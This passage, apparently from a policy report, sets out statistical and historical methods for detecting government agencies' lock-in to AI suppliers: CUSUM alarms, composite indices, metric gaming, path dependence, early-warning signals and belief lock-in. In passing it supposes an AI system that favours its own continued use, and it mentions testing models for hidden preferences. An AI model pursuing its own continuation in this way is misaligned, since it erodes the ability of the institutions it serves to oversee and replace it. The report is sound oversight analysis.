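Even a correlation of 0.1 between indicators removes a large part of the benefit of combining them. An overseer can reduce the correlation by adjusting for the shared cause, for example by dividing a company's lobbying spending by its revenue, or by comparing an agency's AI spending with its spending on other software. The overseer can also pair indicators that go wrong for different reasons. A supplier's rapid growth might cause false alarms in both lobbying and contract records, but it has little to do with whether caseworkers catch planted errors.

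### How to detect a slow drift

Each indicator so far has been a single yes-or-no test, but dependence usually builds up over years, in steps too small to stand out. Suppose staff at the benefits office ask the supplier an average of 40 questions a quarter about how to interpret the office's own rules, with a standard deviation of 10. If the average rises to 45, a rule that raises an alarm only when a quarter's count reaches 70, three standard deviations above the baseline, would take about 160 quarters, or 40 years, on average to detect the change.

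The statistician E. S. Page proposed a better method in 1954, called the cumulative sum. It keeps a running total of how far the readings exceed the baseline:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − baseline − k)

- x(t) is the latest reading, measured in standard deviations like everything else in the formula.
- S(t) is the running total, which starts at zero and can never fall below it.
- k is an allowance that the rule subtracts every time, so that ordinary ups and downs fade away. The best value is half the shift the overseer wants to detect.
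- h is the alarm level. The rule gives an alarm when S(t) goes above it.

The office sets k at 0.25 to look for a shift of 0.5 standard deviations. Suppose the next four quarters bring 49, 36, 51 and 46 questions, which are 0.9 standard deviations above the baseline, 0.4 below, 1.1 above and 0.6 above. The total goes to 0.65, back to 0, and then to 0.85 and 1.20, because the effect of a single busy quarter soon disappears while a run of slightly busy quarters adds up.

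With h at 4 and no random variation, a steady shift of 0.5 would add 0.25 a quarter to the total, which would reach the alarm level after 16 quarters, or four years. Variation in real readings shortens the average wait to about 13 quarters, because a few high readings can set off the alarm early while low ones cannot push the total below zero. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides by Bourazas (2026), gives the approximation used for that estimate. It also gives the alarm levels in the other rows of this table, from which the waiting times are calculated.

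| Alarm level (h) | Average quarters before detecting the shift | Average quarters between false alarms, one agency | False alarms per quarter, 1,000 agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.34 | 11 | 50 | 20 |
| 4 | 13 | 77 | 13 |
| 5.597 | 19 | 200 | 5 |
| 8.585 | 31 | 1,000 | 1 |

An alarm threshold of 4 looks sensible for one agency, which would have a false alarm about every 19 years. But an overseer watching 1,000 agencies would have 13 false alarms every quarter. Raising the threshold to 8.585 cuts this to one a quarter, but the average time to detect a real change grows to nearly eight years, by which time many of the caseworkers who remember the old system may have left.

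Better data improves both speed and accuracy. If the office could halve the random variation, the same rise would equal one standard deviation. With k at 0.5 and h at 2.849, detection would take about six quarters, with one false alarm per 100 quarters. *A simulation study to evaluate the performance of five statistical monitoring methods* found a similar benefit for a livestock disease that spread slowly over a year. Testing more herds each week at least halved the time cumulative sums needed to detect the rise in every run. For a benefits office, the equivalent might be full usage logs instead of a quarterly sample.

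These waiting times assume that each quarter's random variation is independent of the last, which is often untrue of office records. A backlog in March may still be there in June. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings shortened the gap between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. The usual remedy is to forecast each reading from the previous ones and apply the rule to the forecasting errors. But a forecast that adapts too well will predict the drift too, leaving little of it in the errors for the rule to detect.

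### A baseline that follows the drift

Updating a baseline can cause the same problem. Suppose the number of questions rises by one every quarter. Measured against a fixed baseline of 40, and ignoring random variation, the total passes 4 in the eleventh quarter. If the overseer instead uses the average of the previous four quarters, the baseline is always 2.5 questions below the latest figure. That is 0.25 standard deviations, the same amount that k removes, so the total has no tendency to grow. After ten years staff would be asking 80 questions a quarter, twice as many as at the start, and the overseer would probably have seen only false alarms.

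Disease researchers have developed ways to keep outbreak data out of the baseline they use to detect outbreaks. Díaz-Cao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the application of sequence data to the identification of outbreaks*, looked for new strains of a pig virus by comparing four recent weeks with a baseline of 157 weeks. They tried leaving a four-week gap between the two, called a guard band, so that the early phase of an outbreak would not raise the baseline. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* also filtered likely outbreak signals out of the baseline.

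A four-week gap suits a virus that spreads through a farm in two or three weeks, but detecting dependence on a supplier would need a gap of years. Filtering helps even less, since a slow drift may never produce a reading high enough to filter. Setting the baseline before an agency adopts the system and leaving it unchanged would be simpler. The overseer would still have to reset the baseline occasionally, for example if a new law doubled the number of claims, but it should record the reason and keep the old series running alongside the new one.

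### What happened when a regulator used this kind of alarm

Researchers at Imperial College London, for example, have monitored English hospitals since 2007 for unusually high death rates in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. They use a statistical control chart, a family of methods that includes the cumulative sum, and send every alert to the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator. In *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) counted 860 alerts in nine and a half years, about 90 a year.

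The researchers set the threshold so that each chart had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm over 12 months. With 154 hospital trusts and 122 groups there could be almost 19,000 charts, so chance alone might produce up to 19 alerts a year. People review each alert before anyone contacts the hospital. The researchers withheld about a quarter of the alerts, including some based on very few deaths.

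The regulator pursued 154 alerts. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69 per cent of these cases and problems with how staff recorded diagnoses in 50 per cent. In a quarter of cases, they thought poor care might have affected patients. These results are encouraging, but the hospitals investigated themselves, and a careful review of two dozen patient files might find something to improve at any hospital. Reviewing some hospitals without alerts would have shown how much the alerts added.

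Hospitals reported problems with care in 75 per cent of single alerts but only 52 per cent of cases where the same condition had triggered more than one alert within a year, so a repeated alert was not stronger evidence of a problem. This may be because a lasting quirk in a hospital's patients or records can keep setting off the same alert.

The process was also slow. A typical alert letter went out 15 weeks after the death rate crossed the threshold, and the regulator took another 23 weeks to close the case. An overseer of AI suppliers would have to add similar delays to the waiting times in the table.

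### One score or several?

An overseer with ten indicators could combine them into one score or watch each separately. In *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose an index that is still a concept without data. For each pair of actors, such as a technology company and a government, it would describe one actor's resources, how it can use them, which of the other's actions it can affect and by how much, and what both sides give up as a result. They consider it futile to look for a single number for an actor's total power, because a company may have a lot of power over universities and little over the state. They would instead publish several measurements and a written report for each pair.

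Their definition of power counts only effects that the more powerful actor would want, so, like Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, it could miss the benefits office. The index also measures power among human actors, so an AI system that favours its own continued use would not appear as a separate actor.

*Tracking AI Influence*, a website about gradual disempowerment, takes the other approach by showing separate indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society on a dashboard, alongside recent news. A reader can see which indicator has moved, but has to decide how much each one matters.

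Separate indicators produce more false alarms than people tend to expect. If ten independent indicators each wrongly flag 10 per cent of healthy agencies, about 65 per cent of those agencies will be flagged at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). To bring this down to 10 per cent, the overseer would have to tighten each indicator until it wrongly flagged only about 1 per cent, and would then miss more real cases.

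A combined score is better at detecting a small rise shared by several indicators, because averaging cancels some of the random variation. Suppose four indicators each rise by 0.5 standard deviations and vary independently. Their average varies half as much as each indicator, so the rise equals a full standard deviation of the average, and the cumulative sum can detect it in about six quarters instead of 13. But if the indicators have a correlation of 0.5, the rise is only 0.63 standard deviations and most of the benefit disappears. An average can also hide serious trouble on one indicator when an agency looks fine on the rest.

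The European Commission has used both approaches together. Its framework for buying cloud computing rates suppliers on eight objectives, such as legal control and supply chains. According to the *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, each supplier gets a level from 0 to 4 on every objective, and its lowest level becomes its overall level. A supplier below the buyer's minimum is excluded, however well it does on the other objectives. A weighted score then ranks the rest. An overseer could likewise use a combined score to look for slow drift, and investigate any agency that fails one of a few critical requirements, such as being able to export its own data.

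### Weights and missing figures

Someone has to choose the weights in a combined score, and the choice can decide the result. In this example, a higher number out of 10 means more cause for concern:

| Agency | Switching cost | Supplier concentration | Growth in scope | Score with equal weights | Score with 60% on switching cost, 20% on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
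| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Agency B looks worse with equal weights, but Agency A looks worse when switching cost gets more weight. The data can't show that either set of weights is wrong.

The cloud framework drew this kind of criticism. According to European Cloud (2026), supply chains count for 20 per cent of the score and environmental performance for 5 per cent. Critics quoted in PPC Land's *EU's cloud sovereignty plan gives more points to efficiency than independence* objected that a company under a foreign government's surveillance laws could still win by scoring well on technical factors. The minimum levels partly address this objection, but the Commission's first tender set the minimum at level 2, which allows "material dependencies" on suppliers outside the EU.

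There are too few confirmed cases of lock-in to calculate which indicator weights best predict it, so the weights have to come from judgment, and experts disagree. Levy Yeyati (2025) found that the leading indexes of countries' readiness for AI diverge and rest on inconsistent concepts. An overseer should therefore recalculate each agency's score with many plausible sets of weights. An agency that ranks near the top under almost all of them deserves attention. If an agency's rank changes a lot with the weights, the overseer should look more closely at its separate indicators.

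Missing figures need similar care because they are rarely missing at random. An agency may have no usage logs because its supplier controls them, which is a form of dependence. Suppose an agency scores 8 on three of five indicators and has no data for the others. If the overseer fills the gaps with a government-wide average of 3, the agency's average falls from 8 to 6. The data support only a range, from 4.8 if both missing values are 0 to 8.8 if both are 10. Publishing that range would also remove any advantage an agency might gain by not reporting.

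### When people learn what is measured

Companies and agencies change their behaviour when they know what an overseer measures. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) describes an example from English ambulance services, which had a target of reaching the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Some services recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just before the limit and very few just after it.

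A supplier could shift its lobbying to a trade association, or sell through several resellers to make a market look competitive. EuroStack (2025), which campaigns for a European technology industry, warns of "sovereignty-washing", in which foreign cloud companies market tailored products as sovereign. An agency manager who wants to avoid a review might also split a purchase to stay below a reporting threshold, or sign a contract with a second supplier and send it no work.

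Auditors can look for clusters of values just below a threshold, as in the ambulance records. They can also check a random sample of reported figures against original documents. The European Commission found that relying on suppliers' own declarations took its evaluators a lot of effort, and it wants more standardised questions and evidence. Keeping the exact thresholds secret would make them harder to exploit, but agencies could not then challenge a flag properly. Including measures that are hard to fake is a better defence. For example, an agency can easily list a second supplier, but it would do well in an unannounced exit test only if it could use one.

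Gaming is mostly a problem with deliberate influence. When dependence grows without anyone intending it, nobody has a reason to disguise it until an overseer starts publishing scores. Early readings may therefore be the least distorted, which is another reason to record a baseline before announcing how agencies will be judged.

### Comparison groups and rival explanations

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not why. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which applied cumulative sums to hospital births, recommends checking the data for errors first. A comparison group, like the one in the panel survey of chatbot users, can then rule out causes that affect every agency, such as a complicated new benefits law. If questions to the supplier rise by 12 a quarter at the benefits office and by 9 at similar offices that use other products, only 3 of the extra questions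 are particular to the benefits office.

The overseer could apply the cumulative sum to the difference between the office and its comparison group, so that a new law would not set off alarms everywhere at once. But this would also hide any growth in dependence that all the offices shared. The overseer should therefore keep a second chart that compares each office with its own past, and include some offices that use little AI in the comparison group, for as long as there are any.

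To explain the remaining change, an auditor can borrow a method that Richards Heuer developed for the CIA, the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists several explanations and looks for evidence that would be likely under one and unlikely under the others. Rising use of a system is nearly useless here, because both lock-in and ordinary satisfaction would produce it. For the benefits office, the list might look like this:

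| Explanation for the extra questions | What else the auditor should find |
|---|---|
| Staff no longer know the rules | Caseworkers do badly on old appeals without the system |
| The rules have become harder | Offices with other suppliers show the same rise |
| The office records questions differently | The rise starts on the day a new form came in |
| Staff are learning a new feature | The number falls again within a few months |

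Interviews would also help, and *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests using them alongside adoption figures. A caseworker could explain in five minutes whether she asks the supplier out of habit or because nobody in the office knows the answer.

The method does not guarantee good judgment. Mandeep Dhami and colleagues (2019) tested it with intelligence analysts and found mixed evidence that it reduced the analysts' tendency to favour what they already believed, and some signs that it made their judgments less consistent. Its main value to an overseer may be the written list, which another auditor can check for a missing explanation before anyone accuses the supplier.

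## Which signs come before lock-in, and which only mark normal adoption?

Rising use of a tool can mean either normal adoption or lock-in. In normal adoption, users can still judge, refuse and replace the tool. A warning sign of lock-in should therefore show that they are losing one of those abilities, however much they use the tool.

In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, David Krueger, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", similarly argues that if everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily lose any power that matters, and many people would welcome the help. He also imagines an AI that gives someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. That person could change an enormous amount but would have very little power, because they could not predict what pressing a button would do.

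Krueger mentions mathematical definitions of power, which roughly measure how well an agent could achieve a wide range of goals from its current position. An auditor could apply this idea by listing ten policies that the legislature might adopt next year and asking how many the benefits office could carry out without its supplier's help. If the number fell from nine to three while use stayed at 90 per cent, the office would have lost power, but the usage figures would not show the loss.

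### How an early lead can decide a market

Lock-in can begin while a market still looks open. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) modelled two technologies competing to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and cannot delay their choice. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Every buyer is rational and knows what each technology currently offers.

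Suppose the buyers are eight benefits offices. Each gets 10 points of value from the system it naturally prefers and 8 from the other, plus 1 point for every office that has already adopted the same system.

| Office | Natural preference | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Adopters of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A | 2 and 1 |
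| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 4 and 1 |
| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 5 and 1 |
| 7 | B | 13 | 11 | A | 6 and 1 |
| 8 | B | 14 | 11 | A | 7 and 1 |

From the sixth office onwards, A's lead outweighs any office's preference for B. But four of the eight offices preferred B, and if the two kinds of office had swapped places in the queue, B would have won seven to one.

Delay also increases the subsidy needed to change the result. A subsidy of just over 1 point would have persuaded the sixth office to choose B, but a ninth office with the same preference would need more than 4 points. Arthur concluded that small subsidies will not revive the losing technology, while large ones may swing the whole market and drive out the winner.

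Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces an example from Arthur in which each adoption adds only 0.1 points, so a technology must lead by more than 20 adopters before everyone chooses it. With random arrivals, it takes 441 adoptions on average for either side to build a lead of 21. In a race of that length, the winner would have 231 adopters and the loser 210. An overseer checking market shares would find 52 per cent against 48, and might report healthy competition even though everyone who adopted from then on would choose the leader.

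The model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) predicts lock-in only if the benefits of adoption keep growing. If they level off, both technologies can survive. It is uncertain how far this applies to government AI. Shared instructions and experienced staff would favour the leading system, but a chatbot that understands ordinary English takes much less learning than a new programming language. The model also assumes that nobody owns the technologies, whereas an AI supplier can cut its price to catch up, as several did in the OneGov deals. However, the paper also found that buyers' forecasts of what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

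### The argument over the QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to stop the metal typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs that could not jam were appearing. Then teachers of touch typing adopted QWERTY. Employers bought the machines that typists knew, which led more learners to choose the same keyboard. By the mid-1890s QWERTY was becoming the standard, just as better engineering removed the original reason for it.

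David noticed that it was getting cheaper for manufacturers to change a machine's keyboard but more expensive to retrain the growing number of typists, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Something similar could happen with AI if models become easier to swap while staff forget how to work without them. An auditor who tracked only the technical cost of a swap could report that dependence was falling when it was rising.

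David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, applied similar reasoning to organisations. He wrote that people need information channels and codes to work together, and he compared these to long-lasting equipment. The benefits office's instructions to its AI system are such a code, and the office could not replace them by buying a different model.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis denied that QWERTY was a costly mistake. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout, the Dvorak keyboard, paid for itself within ten days. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis showed these experiments to be dubious and cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. If retraining takes a typist 20 working days and makes her 4 per cent faster, she would need 500 working days, or about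 two years, to recover the lost time, and few employers would pay for that.

Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, found that the QWERTY layout was a highly efficient answer to the technical problems of its time. But Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how typing schools helped QWERTY win. The claim that early events shaped the outcome has therefore held up better than the claim that they did great harm.

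Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish harmless persistence from avoidable error. Someone may part their hair on the left for life because of a childhood whim and lose nothing by it. A choice can also turn out badly even though it was the best one available given what people knew at the time, which is regrettable but not inefficient. They call an outcome a market failure only when people could have recognised and reached a better one but did not. If the losses from leaving would outweigh the gains, staying is sensible.

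That is a good test of whether the benefits office is wasting money, but the office could pass it every year and still soften bills to protect its supplier. Government offices also fall outside the private markets where Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in. The two economists acknowledged that "less is known" about other settings.

### Control is easiest before anyone knows the effects

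Waiting for proof of harm can leave a technology hard to change. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote David Collingridge's 1980 account of the problem. While a technology is young enough to change easily, people do not know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives one reason, which is that groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed around it by then. In the benefits office, these might include the managers who won promotion for introducing the system and the consultants who maintain it.

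Collingridge preferred decisions that people can easily correct if they prove wrong. He looked for features that make a technology inflexible, such as long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and a need for special infrastructure. An overseer can check these before anyone knows what the technology will do. A chatbot that an agency pays for by the token looks flexible on all four, unlike a custom system for sorting appeals that takes three years to build.

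But Collingridge developed the list from cases such as nuclear power and large irrigation schemes. It would miss a cheap chatbot that an office can cancel in a day, even if the staff no longer know how to do the chatbot's work. Genus and Stirling also describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle, in which planners expand supply because they expect demand to grow, and demand grows because the supply is there. An office that stops training caseworkers because it expects AI to do their work may likewise make its forecast come true.

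### Do institutions recover more slowly before they tip?

Ecologists have looked for warnings in how a system responds to small shocks. A shallow lake can absorb fertiliser for years and stay clear, then suddenly turn murky. Cutting the fertiliser back to last year's level may not clear it, because the plants that kept the water clear have gone. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) argued that systems close to such a tipping point tend to recover more slowly from disturbances.

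A simple model shows why. Let x be the state of the system, with

dx/dt = γ(x − a)(x − b)

- a is the normal state, to which the system returns after a small disturbance.
- b is the tipping point, which is larger than a.
- γ sets how fast the system moves.

Near the normal state a, a small disturbance fades at the rate γ(b − a), where b is the tipping point. If the gap between a and b shrinks to a quarter of its size, recovery takes four times as long. If the gap disappears, the system does not recover.

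Slow recovery also shows up in ordinary records. Each reading resembles the one before it more closely, because the effects of earlier shocks have not worn off, and the swings get larger as these effects pile up. If a fraction α of each quarter's deviation carries over into the next, the variance of the readings is σ² ÷ (1 − α²), where σ² is the variance of the new shocks. When α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance almost quadruples, from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ².

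To apply this to the benefits office, the auditor would have to measure how well staff cope while the AI system is down. Timing how long the backlog takes to clear after each outage could mislead, because the system helps to clear it once it returns, and a highly dependent office might therefore recover very quickly.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing. This is strong evidence that the signals can work, although the researchers were causing the shift and knew where to look.

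Results from ordinary monitoring data have been less encouraging. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plant and animal plankton in nine lakes. Only four of the 18 data series showed the kind of tipping point the theory describes. Most of the signals did no better than chance at predicting change, even when the researchers used the data processing that gave the best results. A recent machine-learning method also did poorly.

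False alarms can also be systematic. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always produce the signals without ever tipping. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, report that earlier work on nonbiological systems found that the strength of the signals depends partly on how fast the transition happens. If a minister abolishes the manual claims team overnight, there may be no gradual change to detect beforehand.

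Some evidence from human societies suggests that recovery slows before upheaval. Scheffer and colleagues (2021) used tree-ring dates from timber to track building activity among the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest, and found signs of slowing recovery before several major upheavals. Sean Downey and colleagues (2016) reported similar signals before population collapses in Neolithic Europe. Both teams knew when the upheavals had happened, and they studied whole societies over centuries. No one appears to have run a comparable test on a modern office that was becoming dependent on a supplier. Five years of quarterly records would give such an office only 20 readings, so slower recovery is more useful as a reason to run an exit test than as a way to predict the date of lock-in.

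### Can beliefs lock in?

A population could also become stuck with a belief. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a loop in which a language model learns people's opinions, repeats them to other people, and then learns from the opinions it has influenced. In the paper's mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. The users make their own observations and consult the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs. But each user treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, without realising that it already includes their own earlier view.

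Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's. The group becomes certain of a false answer if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.08, the product of all three is 0.64, and the group reaches the truth as new observations accumulate. With both weights at 0.12, the product is 1.44. Every trip around the loop then makes the old evidence count for more, and new observations, which arrive at a steady rate, can't outweigh it. The result shows that the group will be wrong, but the error could be small. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may trust an AI less when it draws on a larger crowd, so a large population doesn't automatically meet the condition.

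They then built a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four political and social topics, taken from Reddit posts. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an AI authority that could see everyone's views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Language models played every part, so the result shows how lock-in could happen among models, and real people may be more stubborn.

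The real-world data came from 837,989 ChatGPT conversations by 167,062 users of the website WildChat. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over time, this variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could examine. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety pointed downwards after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

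Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Users might have started asking a new version for different things. Less variety is also ambiguous, because a population that drops a misconception becomes less varied too. To tell learning from lock-in, a researcher could show people good evidence against the shared belief and see whether they change their minds. The simulation did not include that step, and Qiu and colleagues want future versions to add new evidence.

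### Six candidate signs

Each sign in the table below could appear before lock-in, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would separate the two | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit time rises faster than use | The office has taken on harder work, or security approval now takes longer | Repeat the exit test on the same old tasks, and time the approval separately | Measures dependence directly, but repeated tests are rare |
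| Staff lose the skill to do or judge the work | They have moved to more useful work | See whether they can still judge old cases, and how soon the office could hire people who can | Moderate for individuals, weak for institutions |
| The supplier sets the criteria for judging its own product | It knows the product best | Ask outside experts to write their own criteria, and see whether the ranking changes | Weak, mostly a plausible argument |
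| Fewer companies bid and fewer staff object | The product is good and people like it | Ask companies why they did not bid, and interview staff anonymously | Easy to count, but weak on its own |
| Reviewers miss planted errors | They have more work, or the errors are subtler | Show them the same errors under a colleague's name | Good evidence of misplaced trust, little evidence about lock-in |
| Influence in one channel feeds another | A successful company is growing everywhere at once | See whether rules soften first at the agencies that depend on it most | Weak, mostly theory |

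Exit time is the best of these because it comes closest to the definition of lock-in. Suppose three yearly tests find that the benefits office uses AI for 40, 60 and then 80 per cent of its letters. If its exit time rises from 4 weeks to 6 and then 8, leaving has become harder only in proportion to use. If it rises from 4 weeks to 9 and then 20, something else is also making it harder to leave, perhaps the retirement of the last experienced caseworkers.

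Falling investment in skills may give an earlier warning. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take over the task. The training budget could therefore shrink before the AI system does much of the work. This may be innocent, since nobody needs to preserve every skill that a machine has replaced, such as fast typing, but an office still needs enough people who can recognise a wrong decision.

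A supplier can end up setting the criteria for its own product without any bad intent. The Veterans Affairs officials who struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor might reasonably have asked a vendor for help. But the criteria may then favor whatever that vendor does well. If the benefits office's supplier suggests measuring letters per hour, its fast system will score well even if more claimants win their appeals. An auditor could score the same products on speed, accuracy and successful appeals, and see whether the supplier's product still comes first.

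An overseer could investigate why fewer companies bid by offering to pay part of a rival's bidding costs. If new bidders then appeared, the earlier contest was probably too expensive to enter or its outcome too predictable. Planting errors in the AI system's work instead tests whether staff check it. An office whose staff approve everything has a problem, but it may still be able to leave its supplier within a week.

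Influence that spreads from one channel to another could do the most damage if it reinforced itself. Suppose the benefits office's switching cost rises by 10 per cent, so the office argues for softer rules on moving data between suppliers. If those rules add another 5 per cent, and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total increase approaches 20 per cent but never exceeds it. If each round added more than the one before, the cost would keep climbing. An overseer who finds a feedback loop should therefore estimate its strength before predicting runaway growth.

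### What was visible in past cases?

Britain's tax authority resembled the benefits office in many ways and showed several of the warning signs, yet its outsourcing arrangement proved reversible. In 1994 the Inland Revenue outsourced its computing to the American company EDS, and in 2004 a group led by Capgemini took over the work. By 2014, according to the National Audit Office, the later contract was on course to cost about £10.4 billion, compared with an original estimate of £4.1 billion. Members of parliament doubted that the authority had the skills to replace the contract, but it ended the contract in 2017 and brought much of the work in-house, partly by hiring the supplier's staff.

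Railways show that heavy use can be a poor sign of lock-in. Puffert describes six widely used track gauges in North America by the 1870s. Every train in a region depended completely on the local gauge. Yet in 1886, after months of preparation, railways across the American South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. Judging by use alone, an auditor would have predicted permanent lock-in. The companies' joint planning and the small difference between the two gauges, about three inches, were better clues to whether the railways could switch. Spain kept its own gauge, partly because conversion would have cost an estimated $5 billion.

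Britain's railways used small coal wagons for much longer than they should have. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the wagons as outdated in 1915, but they stayed in use until after the Second World War. Peter Scott, whose research Puffert summarises, estimated that larger wagons and better equipment would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent, though the historian Va Nee Van Vleck defended the small wagons as convenient for local deliveries. The collieries owned many of the wagons, and the law obliged railways to carry them or pay compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The wagons disappeared only after the government took over the railways and the coal industry.

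All of those obstacles were visible beforehand, but only the exit-time sign would have captured them, and only if the estimate had included time for negotiations as well as engineering. An overseer of AI could also ask how many separate parties would have to agree before an agency could leave. A benefits office that shares a system with 40 local councils may find that system harder to replace than an office that uses it alone.

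Credit ratings are an example of an outside judgment becoming part of government. In 1936 American regulators restricted banks' purchases of bonds that rating manuals classed as speculative, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began using ratings from recognised agencies in its own rules. By the early 2000s mergers had left only three recognised agencies. They rated the energy company Enron as a safe investment until four days before its bankruptcy in 2001. At least three of the signs were therefore visible years before the 2008 financial crisis: regulators were relying on someone else's judgment, few rivals remained, and a serious error had gone unnoticed.

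After that crisis, Congress ordered federal agencies to remove their references to ratings. A decade later the same three companies still issued about 95 per cent of outstanding ratings. Investors were used to the ratings and kept asking for them even after the government changed its rules. Some of that demand may reflect the ratings' usefulness, so the companies' market share alone does not prove lock-in.

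These cases are too few and too famous to show how often the signs correctly predict lock-in. The tax authority's exit is a reason not to treat the signs as a forecast, because an overseer who declared in 2014 that the authority was permanently trapped would have been wrong within three years.

### The difference between costly and irreversible

An exit is costly if someone has the authority and money to complete it but would have to give up a lot. It is irreversible if no available money or effort could restore the earlier choice in time to matter. This could happen if nobody is left who can do the work or teach it, or if the people who would have ordered the exit have lost the power to do so.

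Whether an institution is locked in depends on who is paying. If a benefits office needs $3 million to leave its supplier and can spare only $200,000 a year, it is locked in, even though the national treasury could easily pay. An overseer should therefore record which institution cannot afford to leave, and whether a higher one could pay instead.

The time needed to leave an AI system matters as much as the money. Suppose a government could rebuild its manual claims service in four years by hiring retired caseworkers to train new ones. It could reverse the loss within a decade, but not during a six-month dispute with the supplier. Once the retired caseworkers had died, rebuilding could take much longer. An overseer could record the time and money needed to leave, and the date after which that estimate would no longer hold.

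No public case yet shows irreversible lock-in to an AI system. The Pentagon replaced Claude, although it did so with other AI, and civilian agencies have dropped several specialised tools. The study of WildChat users found at most reduced variety, not beliefs that nobody could change. The permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe remains a prediction.

The lack of such cases is only mildly reassuring, because most government chatbots are less than two years old. If 8 per cent of an office's experienced staff leave each year and nobody replaces their skills, about half will still be there after eight years. An office that tried to stop using AI now could therefore still draw on people who learned the job without it. Stronger evidence of irreversible lock-in would come from an institution that had the money, legal authority and several years to stop using a system, made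 a serious attempt, and still could not do its work without it.

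## Who could do the detecting, and with what powers?

Several public bodies would hold records about the benefits office, but none would hold all of them. A lobbying registrar would have an empty file on the supplier, an audit office could read the contracts, and the legislature would have both versions of the inspection bill. Someone would have to put these records together. Some of the most useful ones, such as an estimate of how long the office would need to leave its supplier, might not exist.

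### Who holds the data?

Powers differ between countries, but the usual division looks like this:

| Body | What it can obtain | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying registrar | The reports that lobbyists must file | Contacts that the law exempts |
| Audit office | Agencies' contracts, payments and internal files | Most of the supplier's own records |
| Competition authority | Companies' prices, internal documents and deals with one another | Whether an agency's staff can still do their work |
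| Financial supervisor | Banks' supplier contracts and exit plans | Everything outside finance |
| Election or foreign-interference agency | Political donations, or evidence of hidden foreign campaigns | A supplier that acts openly and asks for nothing |
| EU AI Office | Developers' documentation, and access to general-purpose models for testing | How each customer uses a model |
| National AI safety institute | Models and data that developers agree to share | Anything a developer refuses to share |

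Competition authorities have some of the strongest powers over companies. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their investments and partnerships. Its staff reported a year later that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud providers. Authorities could use the same power to uncover a supplier's plans to raise prices after a cheap trial, but not to find out whether caseworkers remember the rules.

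AI safety institutes have the technical staff to test a model for hidden preferences, but the first ones have no power to demand access or stop a release. Bollinger and colleagues credit the British institute with earning enough trust to test leading models before release, but warn that this access depends on the companies' goodwill. An institute that needs a company's cooperation may also hesitate to criticise it.

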